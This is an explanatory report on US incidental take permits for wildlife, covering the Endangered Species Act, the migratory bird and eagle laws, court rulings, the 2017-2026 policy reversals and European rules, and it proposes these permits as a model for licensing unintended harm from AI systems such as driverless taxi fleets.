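# Incidental take permits for wildlife as a model for licensing unintended harm from AI systems

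## What incidental take is and which laws govern it

In United States wildlife law, incidental take is the killing, injuring or capture of a protected animal during a lawful activity that has some other purpose. For example, a wind turbine may strike an eagle, a power line may electrocute a hawk that perches on it, or a sea turtle may drown after swallowing a hook on a longline, a fishing line many miles long with baited hooks along its length. The operators would rather the animals had lived, but they know that more will die if they carry on for long enough.

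Governments could ban activities that unintentionally kill wildlife, or tolerate the deaths. Since the early 1980s, US agencies have often taken a middle course, the incidental take permit, which lets a named operator cause a stated amount of take on condition that the operator reduces, offsets and counts it. Similar permits may be useful for AI systems, which can injure people even when neither the developer (the company that built the system) nor the operator (the one that put it to use) intended harm. People who write rules for AI face a similar choice between banning a useful system and tolerating its accidents.

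### The statutory words

In old hunting law, to "take" a wild animal meant to kill or capture it. American statutes broaden the term by listing the acts it covers. The Endangered Species Act's definition, which appears in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 3. Definitions*, lists ten: harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture and collect. It also includes attempts, so a person can take an animal without injuring it.

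The U.S. Congress' *Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1982* gave "incidental" its legal meaning by allowing permits for take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of," an otherwise lawful activity. A poacher who nets the wrong species cannot use the provision, because poaching is unlawful. Take can be incidental even when it is foreseen. A wind company that expects its turbines to kill five eagles a year still takes them incidentally, since killing eagles is not why it runs turbines. Congress clearly had foreseen deaths in mind, because it required every applicant to describe the take's probable impact.

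In 2026 the two agencies that administer the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service (together "the Services"), narrowed their reading of "take". Since 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service's regulations had counted some destruction of habitat as "harm", for example where a landowner's clearing of trees killed or injured protected birds by ending their breeding. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) removed that definition, effective 14 September 2026. The Services now hold that take covers only acts aimed at a particular animal. Yet they kept permits for unintended take, and gave the example of a crew that fishes for a common species and inevitably catches an endangered one. It is unclear how far the ban still covers kills by a turbine, which, unlike fishing, is not aimed at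 any animal. The Services will not reopen permits issued before the change. Price (2026), in *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act*, reported several lawsuits over the year's changes to the Act and a protest letter from former agency directors of both parties. By October the Justice Department was defending the rescission, according to Fortozo (2026), in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*.

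### How many birds die this way

The figures below are national estimates of bird deaths. Most of the central figures come from *What's Killing Birds in the US?* (2025), a summary by the wildlife consultancy Western EcoSystems Technology. *Bird–building collisions in the United States*, a pooled analysis of 23 studies, gives the range for buildings, and E&E News' *Wind turbines aren't the biggest threat to birds* gives the range for turbines. The ornithologist Scott Loss and his colleagues produced the other ranges and the electrocution figure between 2013 and 2015.

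| Cause | Central estimate, US birds a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2.4 billion | 1.3 to 4.0 billion |
| Buildings | 599 million | 365 to 988 million |
| Collisions with power lines | 22.8 million | 8 to 57 million |
| Electrocution on power lines | 5.6 million | 0.9 to 11.6 million |
| Wind turbines | 304,217 | 140,438 to 327,586 |

The building figure is probably too low, because earlier counts relied on birds found dead at the foot of the building. American Bird Conservancy's *New Study Confirms Building Collisions Kill Over One Billion Birds Annually* (2024) reports that only 40 percent of more than 3,000 injured birds brought to wildlife rehabilitators survived, even with good care. According to Gizmodo's *Bird Deaths From Window Strikes Are Way Higher Than We Ever Imagined*, the researchers applied that survival rate to the yearly number of collisions and estimated more than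 1.09 billion deaths. Birds taken to rehabilitators are not a random sample of birds that hit glass, so the estimate is less precise than it looks, but it is harder to dispute that the earlier counts were too low.

Estimates for turbines used to vary far more, from 10,000 to 573,000 birds a year, partly because analysts had lumped modern single-pole towers together with the older lattice towers that operators are taking down. *Estimates of Bird Collision Mortality at Wind Facilities* set out to remove this source of variation. The newest data are in *Summary of Bird Fatality Monitoring Data Contained in AWWIC* (Schauber, Butryn and Felton, 2025), which covers 331 monitoring studies from 254 wind projects. The median is 1.9 dead birds per megawatt of capacity per year. Multiplied by the 161,000 megawatts installed in the United States, this gives about 306,000 a year, close to the consultancy's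 total. A national total based on the median may well be low, however, because a few sites kill many more birds than the median site. The wind companies also chose whether to share their unpublished results.

The same data also illustrate incidental take fairly well. Searchers found no carcass in 98.1 percent of their visits to a turbine, but 98 percent of the studies recorded at least one dead bird. A death is unlikely at any one turbine on any one day but close to certain across a wind farm over a year. An agency can therefore set a number of deaths in advance, even though each one is an accident.

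The number of birds killed is a poor measure of the harm to a population. Hunters shoot 40 to 50 million game birds a year, but Western EcoSystems Technology points out that ducks and geese have increased over the past half century, because the states and the federal government manage hunting and hunters have paid for habitat. Audubon's *The State of the Science on Land-Based Wind Energy and Birds* explains that each additional golden eagle death has a greater effect on the population because golden eagles are few and breed slowly. Companies report eagle deaths to the Fish and Wildlife Service under a separate law, and many leave them out of the data they share, so the turbine database is an incomplete record of those deaths.

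Permits mostly concern the bottom rows of the table. A wind farm has one owner, a known site and a business that an agency can put conditions on, while cats and windows have tens of millions of owners and no federal agency licenses either.

### The four statutes

The oldest of the federal laws is the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which Congress passed to carry out a treaty with Great Britain. The Fish and Wildlife Service administers the Act, which bans hunting, capturing or killing almost any native bird unless a regulation allows it. The text of the basic offence, a misdemeanour, does not require intent, so a hunter who mistakes a protected duck for legal game still commits it. Whether the ban covers birds that die at turbines or in oil pits has long been disputed, and since April 2025 the Interior Department has held that it does not. The Act has no general permit for incidental take.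 The Fish and Wildlife Service began work on one in 2021 and, as Harvard Law School's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* records, dropped it in April 2025.

The same agency administers the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which makes it illegal to "molest" or "disturb" eagles, among other acts. Congress removed the word "willfully" before "molest" in 1972, according to the notes to the statute on the legal database Casemine. A criminal conviction still requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or with wanton disregard for the consequences, but the government can impose a civil penalty without proving either. The Fish and Wildlife Service created a permit for unintended eagle take in 2009, and in 2024 it added a simpler general permit for wind farms and power lines.

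The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 covers whales, dolphins, seals and other marine mammals, and defines take as harassing, hunting, capturing or killing them, or attempting to. The National Marine Fisheries Service is responsible for most of these species, and the Fish and Wildlife Service for polar bears, walruses, sea otters and manatees. Civil penalties require no proof of intent, but a criminal conviction requires a knowing violation. Congress addressed accidental deaths in fishing gear from the start because tuna boats were drowning large numbers of dolphins. In 1981 it also allowed other industries, such as offshore oil, to seek authorization for incidental take.

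The turtle on the longline comes under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which protects more than 1,600 listed species in the United States. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles those on land and in fresh water, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles most of those in the sea. Section 9 prohibits anyone from taking endangered animals, on public or private land. For threatened animals, which are at less risk, the Services now decide species by species whether the ban applies. According to Moore and Reagan (2026), two practising lawyers, the civil penalty can be $65,653 for knowingly taking an endangered animal and $1,659 for taking one unintentionally, with each animal a separate violation. Prison is possible only for knowing take. Take is knowing if the person meant to do the act that affected the animal, even if they did not know the species was listed. This Act has the most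 developed system of permits for incidental take.

### Why Congress added permits in 1982

For its first nine years, the Endangered Species Act had no such permit for private parties. The government could authorise prohibited take for scientific work or to help the species, and for little else, so a builder whose bulldozers would kill some listed butterflies had no lawful way to proceed.

This was the situation on San Bruno Mountain, about 3,400 acres of open land just south of San Francisco. Landowners wanted to build housing there, but the land was home to the mission blue and other endangered butterflies. The county, the Fish and Wildlife Service, a local group called the Committee to Save San Bruno Mountain and others began a biological study. According to the California Court of Appeal (1987), the study found that brush was spreading over the butterflies' grassland and threatened them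 even if nobody built anything. A strict ban on construction would have preserved land where the butterflies were already declining, but provided no money to clear the brush.

The parties therefore negotiated San Mateo County's *San Bruno Mountain Habitat Conservation Plan* (1982), which allowed limited development and sought "to preserve and enhance habitat". Marsh, the applicant's lawyer, gives the terms in *Conservation Planning Under the Endangered Species Act*. The landowners transferred most of the habitat to the county. The plan would charge each new home up to $20 a year, rising with the cost of living, to maintain the land. Crews would remove gorse, an invasive shrub, and replant disturbed ground from a bank of native seed. In return, the developers could build on the rest of the land and kill some butterflies in doing so.

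Congress amended the Act in October 1982 to make such bargains available everywhere. The legislators' report on the bill named the San Bruno plan as the model, although nobody had yet tried the arrangement. The final plan is dated November 1982, and the Fish and Wildlife Service approved it and issued the first incidental take permit in March 1983.

People disagree about how well the plan worked. Marsh wrote in 1994 that, because of the plan, another butterfly on the mountain, the callippe silverspot, had never needed listing as endangered. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it three years later. Local critics, in FoundSF's *Habitat Conservation Plan Compromises Survival of Native Species*, argue that the agreement let developers destroy habitat without ensuring that anyone restored it. They also object that developers once had to show that the take would help the species, and now only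 have to try to limit the damage. This is slightly unfair to the 1982 text, which also forbids a permit that would appreciably reduce the species' chance of survival and recovery, but they are right that Congress lowered the standard. The permit ran for thirty years, and the county obtained an extension in 2013.

### Six steps

The amendments of 1982 contain, in a page or so, the outline of a complete licensing regime:

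1. **Prohibit.** Section 9 makes take unlawful. Without a ban that covers accidents, nobody needs a permit for them.
2. **Authorise.** Under section 10 a private applicant files a conservation plan and receives a permit. Where a federal agency carries out, funds or approves the project, section 7 provides an equivalent called an incidental take statement.
3. **Predict and limit.** The applicant estimates the impact of the take. The Services must refuse if it would cause jeopardy, the appreciable loss of a species' chance to survive and recover.
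4. **Reduce and offset.** The applicant must minimise and mitigate the impact "to the maximum extent practicable" and show that there is money to do it.
5. **Count.** The permit carries reporting requirements, so that the agency can tell whether the holder is keeping to its terms.
6. **Respond.** The Services must revoke the permit of a holder who does not comply.

The sections below cover wildlife first and then try the same steps on AI systems. A driverless taxi that hits a cyclist causes harm that neither its developer nor its operator wanted. A regulator who knows that a large fleet will eventually hit someone has to decide what, if anything, to authorise.

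## Deciding whether unintended killing is prohibited

The first of the six steps, a ban that covers accidents, determines whether an operator has any reason to go through the other five.

For example, in 2009 Beech Ridge Energy was building wind turbines in West Virginia near caves where endangered Indiana bats hibernate, and had not applied for an incidental take permit. The Animal Welfare Institute sued under the Endangered Species Act. Judge Titus of the federal court in Maryland concluded that the turbines were virtually certain to kill some of the bats, and ruled that the company could run the turbines still under construction only in winter. The company then applied for a permit and received one in 2013.

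### Migratory birds: an offence with no permit

For much of the Migratory Bird Treaty Act's history, officials read it as banning accidental as well as deliberate killing. Its basic offence is one of strict liability, meaning prosecutors need not prove intent or knowledge. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of $15,000. On the broad reading, a utility whose power line electrocuted a hawk had committed a crime, and it could not have made the death lawful by applying for a permit beforehand, because the Act has no general permit for accidental killing.

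In practice, whether the utility was charged depended on the prosecutor. According to a 2018 complaint by the California Attorney General on behalf of several states, the Justice Department prosecuted companies that killed large numbers of birds, for example by spilling oil or leaving chemical waste lagoons uncovered, and the prospect of prosecution gave other companies a reason to take precautions. BP paid the largest penalty, $100 million, for birds killed by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Advocates See Trump’s Move to Kill Wind as Legally Vulnerable*.

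In 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service put this practice in writing with Director's Order 225, under which staff would not prioritize enforcement against companies that followed "beneficial practices" for avoiding bird deaths. The order worked a little like a permit, since companies that took precautions got some protection from enforcement. But it set no limit on the number of deaths, it did not bind the Justice Department, and a later director could cancel it without anyone else's approval.

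Federal courts have never agreed on whether prosecutions for unintended killing are lawful. In *United States v. FMC* (1978), a pesticide maker in New York State had let a poison reach a pond where birds landed and died. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a company that makes a deadly chemical is responsible for where it goes. The judges recognized that the same argument could make a motorist or the owner of a large window liable for killing birds, and left those cases to the good sense of prosecutors and courts.

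Later judges looked for a firmer limit. In *Moon Lake* (1999), a federal court in Colorado refused to dismiss charges against an electricity cooperative whose poles had electrocuted 17 birds of prey, but it confined the offence to deaths that a reasonable operator would foresee. The appeals court that covers Colorado and Kansas adopted a similar limit in *Apollo Energies* (2010), a case about birds that had crawled into oilfield equipment and died. It upheld the convictions of operators who had notice of the problem, and overturned one for an incident that happened before the operator knew of it.

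Two other appeals courts read the Act narrowly. In *Seattle Audubon v. Evans* (1991), environmental groups argued that the government took spotted owls by selling timber from the forest they lived in. The court said that "take" describes the physical acts of hunters and poachers. The case concerned lost habitat, so it left open whether the Act applies when equipment kills a bird directly. *CITGO* (2015) settled this for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court overturned the convictions of a refinery where birds had died in uncovered oil tanks, and held that only deliberate acts done directly to birds count as taking them. After 2015, an operator could be convicted for bird deaths in an uncovered tank in Kansas but not in Texas.

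### What "take" and "kill" mean

People who read the ban broadly start with the word "kill". The Act makes it unlawful to pursue, hunt, take, capture or kill a migratory bird "by any means or in any manner". In ordinary English, a power line that electrocutes a hawk kills it. Congress listed "kill" separately from "hunt" and "capture", so it should cover something they do not. In 1986 Congress also amended the Act to require knowledge for the felony, which concerns the sale of birds, but added no such requirement to the misdemeanour. In 2002, after a court had ruled against Navy bombing practice on a Pacific island, Congress exempted military training from the ban on incidental take, which would make little sense if the ban had never covered such deaths. The foreseeability limit in *Apollo Energies* protects most motorists and window owners, and prosecutors have left them alone for a century.

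The case for the narrow reading starts from what the law's words meant in 1918. To "take" a wild animal then meant to bring it under human control, and the words around "kill" all describe things that people do to a particular animal on purpose. "By any means" covers different methods, such as guns, nets and poison, but a person must still be using them to hunt or kill birds. Strict liability does not change this, because prosecutors must still prove the act even though they need not prove a state of mind. A hunter who shoots a protected duck by mistake has still shot at a duck, while a company that runs a turbine has not directed any act at a bird. Buildings also kill hundreds of millions of birds a year, so the broad reading would make criminals of millions of property owners and let the government choose which of them to charge. The 2002 exemption can be explained as a quick response to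 one lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of the meaning of a law passed 84 years earlier.

The narrow reading is hardest to reconcile with the word "kill". Its supporters must give the word a narrower meaning than it has in everyday speech, and the judge who considered the question in 2020 found the ban on killing unambiguous. The main objection to the broad reading is that it covers birds that die by flying into windows. Limiting liability to foreseeable deaths would not excuse an owner who finds dead birds under the same window every autumn. A general permit would have partly met that objection, because Congress or the Service could have excused small sources and licensed large ones.

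### Five reversals in eight years

Between January 2017 and April 2025, the federal position changed five times. Most of the dates below are in Harvard Law School's chronology. The "opinions" are legal memoranda by the Solicitor, the Interior Department's chief lawyer, and they bind the department's staff.

| Date | Event | Did the ban cover accidental killing? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2017 | The Solicitor issues opinion M-37041 | Yes |
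| 22 December 2017 | Under a new president, the Solicitor's office replaces it with M-37050 | No |
| 11 August 2020 | A federal judge in New York strikes down M-37050 | Yes |
| 7 January 2021 | The Service publishes the narrow reading as a regulation, which takes effect in March | No |
| 4 October 2021 | The Service revokes the regulation from 3 December and starts work on a permit | Yes |
| 11 April 2025 | The Acting Solicitor restores M-37050 in opinion M-37085 | No |
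| 21 April 2025 | The Service abandons the permit | No |

The Department of the Interior's January 2017 opinion, *Incidental Take Prohibited Under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, restated the department's long-held view that the Act prohibits incidental take. According to the law firm Troutman, recent court decisions such as *CITGO* had cast doubt on that view. Eleven months later the department's lawyers reached the opposite conclusion, and in April 2018 the Service told its staff that it would no longer use the Act to regulate incidental take, according to Yung and Woodsmall's *Clipping the Wings of the MBTA* (2018). Environmental groups and eight states sued, and Judge Valerie Caproni ruled for them in 2020.

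The change in October 2021 led the Service to start work on a permit. It asked the public how to authorise incidental take and under what conditions, and by late 2023 it had a draft rule. It withdrew the draft from White House review that December, citing the need to consider further technical comments. If the rule had become final, power companies and wind farms could have applied for permits similar to those under the Endangered Species Act.

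The Acting Solicitor gave two reasons for the reversal in Department of the Interior's one-page *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025). The President had ordered agencies to remove burdens on energy production, and the government had dropped its appeal against Judge Caproni's ruling before a higher court could review it. The Acting Solicitor did not respond to her reading of the statute. Because her ruling still stands, he exempted from the reversal any actions within her court's district, which covers Manhattan, the Bronx and six counties to the north. The Service's position had not changed by May 2026, when U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Incidental Take* (2026), a set of slides for tribal governments, listed the new opinion, the withdrawn permit and the cancellation of Director's Order 225.

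In July 2025 the department announced that it would review how many birds die at wind projects on migration routes and decide whether those deaths count as "incidental" takings under the Act. Harvard Law School points out that the review is in tension with the April opinion. If accidental killing is lawful, the deaths cannot be an offence unless the department interprets the Act differently for wind companies than for oil companies. The announcement came from an administration that opposes wind power, and it illustrates a weakness of relying on enforcement discretion, because officials can choose whom to pursue for reasons unrelated to birds. The department can also put pressure on wind companies in other ways, notably through the eagle act and its separate permits.

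### "Harm" under the Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act has allowed incidental take permits since 1982, and the argument there has been over how much the ban covers, particularly what counts as "harm". In 1981 the Fish and Wildlife Service narrowed its 1975 definition to "an act which actually kills or injures wildlife". Such an act could include changing a habitat so much that animals could no longer breed, feed or shelter. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999.

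Landowners, timber companies and families who depended on logging challenged the definition and lost in the Supreme Court, six to three, in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the ordinary meaning of "harm", the Act's broad purpose, and the permit itself. He reasoned that Congress, having created a permit for incidental take in 1982, must have understood the ban to cover unintended deaths, since a person who wanted to kill an endangered animal on purpose would have no use for such a permit.

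Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, argued that "harm" must resemble the other nine verbs, which describe acts aimed at a particular animal. He added that Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere, by allowing the government to buy land and by limiting what federal agencies may do to it. The permit would still have a use even if the ban covered no other unintended harm, he argued, because a fishing crew captures the endangered fish that come up in its nets. The Services repeated this argument in 2026. It is a fair reply, but it gives the permit a much narrower use than Congress had in mind in 1982, when its model was a housing development on butterfly habitat.

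The Services removed both definitions in a rule published on 14 July 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 43,300), with an effective date of 14 September. Their legal argument depends on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended its practice of accepting any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. The agencies must now find the single best reading. The Services contend that *Sweet Home* established only that the old definition was reasonable, and that Scalia's reading is the best one.

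Opponents reply that the 1995 majority relied on the Act's text and purpose and did not merely defer to the agency, and that Congress has since amended the Act without changing the definition of take. Graham (2025) argues from purpose, quoting the Act's opening aim of conserving "the ecosystems upon which endangered species and threatened species depend". Seth Barsky (2026), a lawyer at Bracewell, called it "certainly unusual" to base a rule on a dissent. The Services can cite Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority but wrote that nothing in the decision stopped the agency from narrowing its regulation later. But she was writing under the old doctrine, which let an agency choose among reasonable readings, and it is harder to argue that the best reading of the Act is one that six justices declined to adopt.

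The rule had left it unclear whether deaths at turbines counted as take, but the Service's director, Brian Nesvik, settled the question for his staff on the day it took effect. In a directive covered by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026), he wrote that cutting down a tree "is not a take of the bats roosting in it" if the person doing so does not mean to kill or capture them. In its guidance on the northern long-eared bat, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) had used the same case, bats that die when someone cuts down their roost tree, as its example of incidental take. Dan Ashe, who led the Service under President Obama, objected in the Associated Press report that the directive frees people from responsibility for "even consequences that can be easily predicted". According to the Center for Biological Diversity's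 *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), the National Marine Fisheries Service has issued a similar memo.

Narrowing the prohibition also narrows the permit system. In the Federal Register, the Services described the two as symmetrical, so that where there is no take, nobody needs a permit, a conservation plan or any offset. Applicants no longer have to describe or offset damage to habitat. The Services also acknowledged that some existing permit holders might give up their permits to avoid paying for mitigation. On Nesvik's reading, the developers on San Bruno Mountain could have used their bulldozers without a permit and would have had no legal reason to pay for clearing the gorse.

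Federal agencies remain under the stricter duty in section 7, which forbids them to jeopardise a species or destroy habitat designated as critical to it. Private operators also face some risk, because the Act lets any citizen sue to stop a violation, as private groups did in the Beech Ridge case. The National Law Review notes that such suits do not depend on the agencies' interpretation. A careful wind company could therefore still want a permit for the bats its turbines might kill, and find that the Service no longer thinks it needs one.

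The courts will decide which reading stands. S&P Global's *Environmental, tribal groups sue to block Trump ESA rule changes to habitat* (2026) reported three lawsuits on the day of publication, and 21 attorneys general later filed another. On 1 October the Center for Biological Diversity and its allies asked to add the Nesvik directive to their case in Seattle. According to Fortozo, the Justice Department asked federal judges in California and South Carolina six days later to quickly decide four of the cases without a trial. No other challenges had got that far, and no judge had yet ruled on whether the rescission was lawful.

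### Europe: accepting the risk

European Union law bans only "deliberate" killing, which looks narrower than the American statutes, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the word broadly. In a 2006 case about fox snares that Spanish authorities had allowed and that might have caught otters, it held that killing is deliberate if the person intended it or at least accepted the possibility. Spain still won, because nobody had proved that otters lived in the area and so the authorities could not have known of the risk.

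The Court applied this test to forestry in 2021, in a Swedish case, and held that the ban covers work done for another purpose, such as logging or building. It added that the ban protects individual animals even where the species is doing well. On 1 August 2025 it applied the same understanding of "deliberate" to wild birds, in a dispute over Estonian regulators' decision to stop logging in the nesting season. A logger in Estonia who cuts down trees knowing that birds are nesting in them therefore kills the birds deliberately, whereas under the Nesvik directive a logger in Oregon who knowingly kills an endangered owl this way has not taken it.

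The European approach also causes difficulty, because every wind farm operator knows that turbines kill birds. On a strict view, every operator therefore kills deliberately and needs an exemption, which the law allows only for listed reasons and where no satisfactory alternative exists. German courts avoided this result by holding that a project breaks the ban only if it "significantly" raises the risk of death above the ordinary risks of the landscape. Developers, conservation groups and the German states then argued over what counted as significant at each wind farm.

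In July 2022 the German parliament wrote the answer into the Federal Nature Conservation Act. It listed 15 species of breeding birds that are prone to collisions, and drew three distances around their nests. For the red kite, a bird of prey that breeds mainly in Germany, they are 500, 1,200 and 3,500 metres:

- Within 500 metres of a nest, the risk from a turbine counts as significant.
- From 500 to 1,200 metres, the authority presumes that it is significant. The developer can rebut this with a study of how the birds use the area, or reduce the risk with precautions such as stopping the turbines while farmers mow nearby, since mowing exposes mice and attracts kites.
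- From 1,200 to 3,500 metres, the presumption runs the other way, and the risk counts only if there is evidence that kites are especially likely to fly near the turbine.
- Beyond 3,500 metres, the risk does not count.

These rules let a developer work out most of the answer from a map before spending money on a site. Their weakness is that the distances depend on judgment. In 2015 an association of Germany's state bird observatories recommended keeping turbines 1,500 metres from red kite nests, but parliament chose a shorter distance while trying to speed up wind power. The rules also require no permit for deaths below the threshold. If a kite dies at a turbine four kilometres from its nest, the death is lawful, and the operator doesn't have to count it or offset it.

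The EU went further for renewable energy in 2023. Under its revised Renewable Energy Directive, a killing does not count as deliberate if the project has adopted the necessary mitigation measures. Much like a permit holder, the operator gains this protection by taking precautions, but the rule sets no limit on the number of deaths.

### A ban that outlasts the project

A wind farm runs for about 25 years, and the San Bruno permit ran for 30. An operator deciding whether to apply for a permit has to guess what the law will be for most of the project's life. From 2017 to 2025, each federal position on whether the unintended killing of migratory birds is prohibited lasted less than two years on average, and companies would often have saved money by delaying precautions.

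After the Solicitor's office narrowed the ban in December 2017, NRECA, the trade association for electric cooperatives, told its members in *Department of Interior Solicitor’s M-Opinion (M-37050)* (2018) that this was an "important and helpful step". Some precautions stopped. Virginia was about to widen a bridge and tunnel crossing at the mouth of the Chesapeake Bay, and the work would cover an artificial island where some 25,000 seabirds nested. The state had been considering a new island for the birds but dropped the idea after federal officials advised in 2018 that such measures were now purely voluntary, the *New York Times* reported in December 2019.

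Companies still faced uncertainty after the ban returned. The Service never finished its permit, so companies that wanted to comply after 2021 could only follow the recommended practices and hope that this was enough. The National Law Review described the missing permit as adding to their long-term uncertainty. Energy companies mostly welcomed the 2026 change to "harm", but their lawyers told S&P Global that it also made projects harder to plan. Permits that operators already hold remain in force, though operators may decide they are no longer worth keeping.

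Therefore, if regulators want the operator of a driverless taxi fleet to apply for a permit and pay for the precautions it requires, they need a ban that the next administration cannot remove with a one-page memo. A statute that plainly covers unintended harm would be harder to reverse than an agency's interpretation of a verb in an old law. Public pressure can sometimes replace law, but not reliably. Virginia's governor changed course in February 2020, and the state prepared an old island fort nearby as a nesting site, even though no federal official would have required it at the time.

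## Choosing the form of permit and obtaining it

An operator seldom has a free choice of permit, because the form depends mostly on the species and on whether a federal agency is involved. A wind farm developer whose turbines on private land may kill endangered bats applies under section 10 of the Endangered Species Act. If the developer also needs a federal licence, for example to fill a wetland, the agency that grants the licence can obtain the authorisation under section 7. The same turbines may kill eagles, which come under a different act with its own permit. A wind farm at sea needs another authorisation, because the noise of driving foundations into the seabed disturbs whales.

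A "challenge" in the table below is a lawsuit against the agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for contesting federal decisions.

| Form | Who applies | Time to obtain | How long it lasts | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10 permit | Company, landowner, county or state | No deadline; months to years | Varies, often decades | The applicant, or others whom the decision harms |
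| Section 7 statement | Federal agency, often for a private applicant | 135 days, plus extensions | Until the project or its known effects change | Applicants, affected businesses, conservation groups |
| Eagle permit, individual | Operator | No deadline | Up to 30 years | The applicant, or others whom the decision harms |
| Eagle permit, general | Operator registers | Immediate | 5 years for turbines and power lines | In practice the rule, since the Service does not review each site |
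| Marine mammal authorisation | Company or agency | 120 days by statute for the one-year kind, usually longer | 1 year for disturbance; up to 5 for deaths (7 for the military) | The applicant, or others whom the decision harms |
| Commercial fishing authorisation | Vessel owner registers | Usually automatic with a fishing permit | 1 year | In practice the agency's fleet-wide decisions |

### Section 10: the applicant writes a plan

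Under section 10 the applicant does most of the work. Its habitat conservation plan must describe the likely impact of the take, the steps it will take to minimise and mitigate that impact, the money available for those steps, and the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. The agency publishes the application and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It must then issue the permit if it finds that:

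- the take will be incidental;
- the applicant will minimise and mitigate the impact as far as practicable;
- the applicant will ensure adequate funding for the plan;
- the take will not cause jeopardy;
- the applicant will carry out any other measures the agency requires.

Only the fourth finding sets a minimum level of protection for the species, and that level is fairly low, since a permit can leave a species slightly worse off. If the applicant meets all five, the agency has no general power to refuse the permit because it dislikes the project.

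Granting the permit is a federal action, so the agency also consults with itself under section 7. It must review the project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) too, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. These reviews take time and give opponents more grounds for a lawsuit. The Beech Ridge wind farm received its permit about four years after the court ruling. The *ESA Amendments Act of 2025* (House Committee on Natural Resources, 2026) would exempt incidental take permits from NEPA.

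Few applicants came forward at first. The Fish and Wildlife Service approved 14 plans in the decade after 1982 and hundreds in the decade after that. The increase followed a 1994 promise that permit holders would not have to supply more land or money if circumstances changed. Larger plans also spread the cost of applying. On San Bruno Mountain, local governments hold the permit and developers build under it, so a builder can follow an existing plan instead of writing one.

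### Section 7: two agencies consult

The National Marine Fisheries Service manages the fishery in which the sea turtle dies on the longline, so authorisation for that death comes through section 7. Section 7 also covers incidental take by state or private projects with federal money or a federal licence, such as a state highway or an interstate gas pipeline. Ward, Crafton and Sheikh (2021), in *Endangered Species Act (ESA) Section 7 Consultation and Infrastructure Projects*, explain that a private company can do much of the early work, including the first studies, but only the federal agency can begin formal consultation, and it remains responsible for the result.

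The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation Procedures*, as they stood in August 2026, set out the steps:

1. **Screening.** The agency asks which listed species may be present, and the Services reply within 30 days. If the project will not affect any of them, the process ends.
2. **Informal consultation.** If the agency thinks the project is unlikely to harm them, it asks the Services to agree in writing. They have 60 days, or up to 120 by agreement. If they agree, the process ends.
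3. **Formal consultation.** Otherwise the agencies spend up to 90 days exchanging information about the project and the species. If a private applicant is involved, they need its consent to extend this by more than 60 days.
4. **Biological opinion.** The Services have 45 more days to write an opinion. They start from the condition of the species, add the effects of the project and of other expected activities nearby, and judge whether the result is likely to be jeopardy or the destruction of critical habitat.

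If the Services conclude that a project would jeopardize a listed species or destroy or adversely modify its critical habitat, they must propose "reasonable and prudent alternatives", which are versions of the project that would avoid this, if any exist. If they conclude that it would not, but some take is reasonably certain, they issue an incidental take statement that gives the expected amount of take or a measurable substitute for it. The statement also lists "reasonable and prudent measures" to reduce the impact, and terms and conditions with specific instructions for carrying them out. In a longline fishery, a measure might be to reduce deaths among hooked turtles, and a term might require every boat to carry tools for removing hooks. Take that complies with the statement is lawful, and the operator needs no other permit under the Act. If the project exceeds the stated amount, the agency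 must start consulting again.

The measures can make only minor changes to a project and cannot alter its basic design, location or timing. The Services therefore have most influence before they write the opinion, while the applicant still fears a finding of jeopardy. In Ward and colleagues' example, a dam's operator might have to leave more water in the river or build fish ladders. The measures could not include offsets until the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Regulations for Interagency Cooperation* (2024) allowed them. The Services made this change because the older practice had let species decline as the remaining losses from many approved projects added up. The provision was still in the regulations in August 2026, although the Services had proposed removing it.

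The best evidence suggests that most section 7 consultations are quick, although critics complain of delay. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li of Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group that campaigns for the Act, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. Most were informal. The median formal consultation took 62 days, and the Service did not stop or extensively change any project by finding jeopardy. The data are the government's own, but they leave out some of the burden, such as the months of surveys before the consultation period begins and the projects that developers redesigned to avoid an unfavorable opinion. They also exclude the National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles some of the most contested cases.

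Litigation can add years. Businesses and conservation groups can both sue over a biological opinion, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a case brought by ranchers and irrigation districts. In 2023, lobster fishermen persuaded a federal appeals court that the National Marine Fisheries Service had used the wrong method to predict how many North Atlantic right whales, a highly endangered species, would die in fishing gear. The agency believed the law required it to assume the worst where the data were uncertain, but the court held that it must look for the best scientific estimate. Congress has also considered changing the process. According to Law360's *Species Protections May Differ By State Under Senate Bill*, a bill to alter consultation for energy and infrastructure projects could protect the same species differently from state to state.

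### Eagles: from individual permits to registration

The eagle act lets the government permit take to protect "other interests in any particular locality", if this is compatible with preserving eagles. In 2009, two years after the bald eagle came off the endangered list, the Fish and Wildlife Service used this clause to create a permit for incidental take. Each permit lasted at most five years, about a fifth of a wind farm's life. No wind farm obtained one until 2014, when the Service allowed Shiloh IV in California to kill up to five golden eagles in five years.

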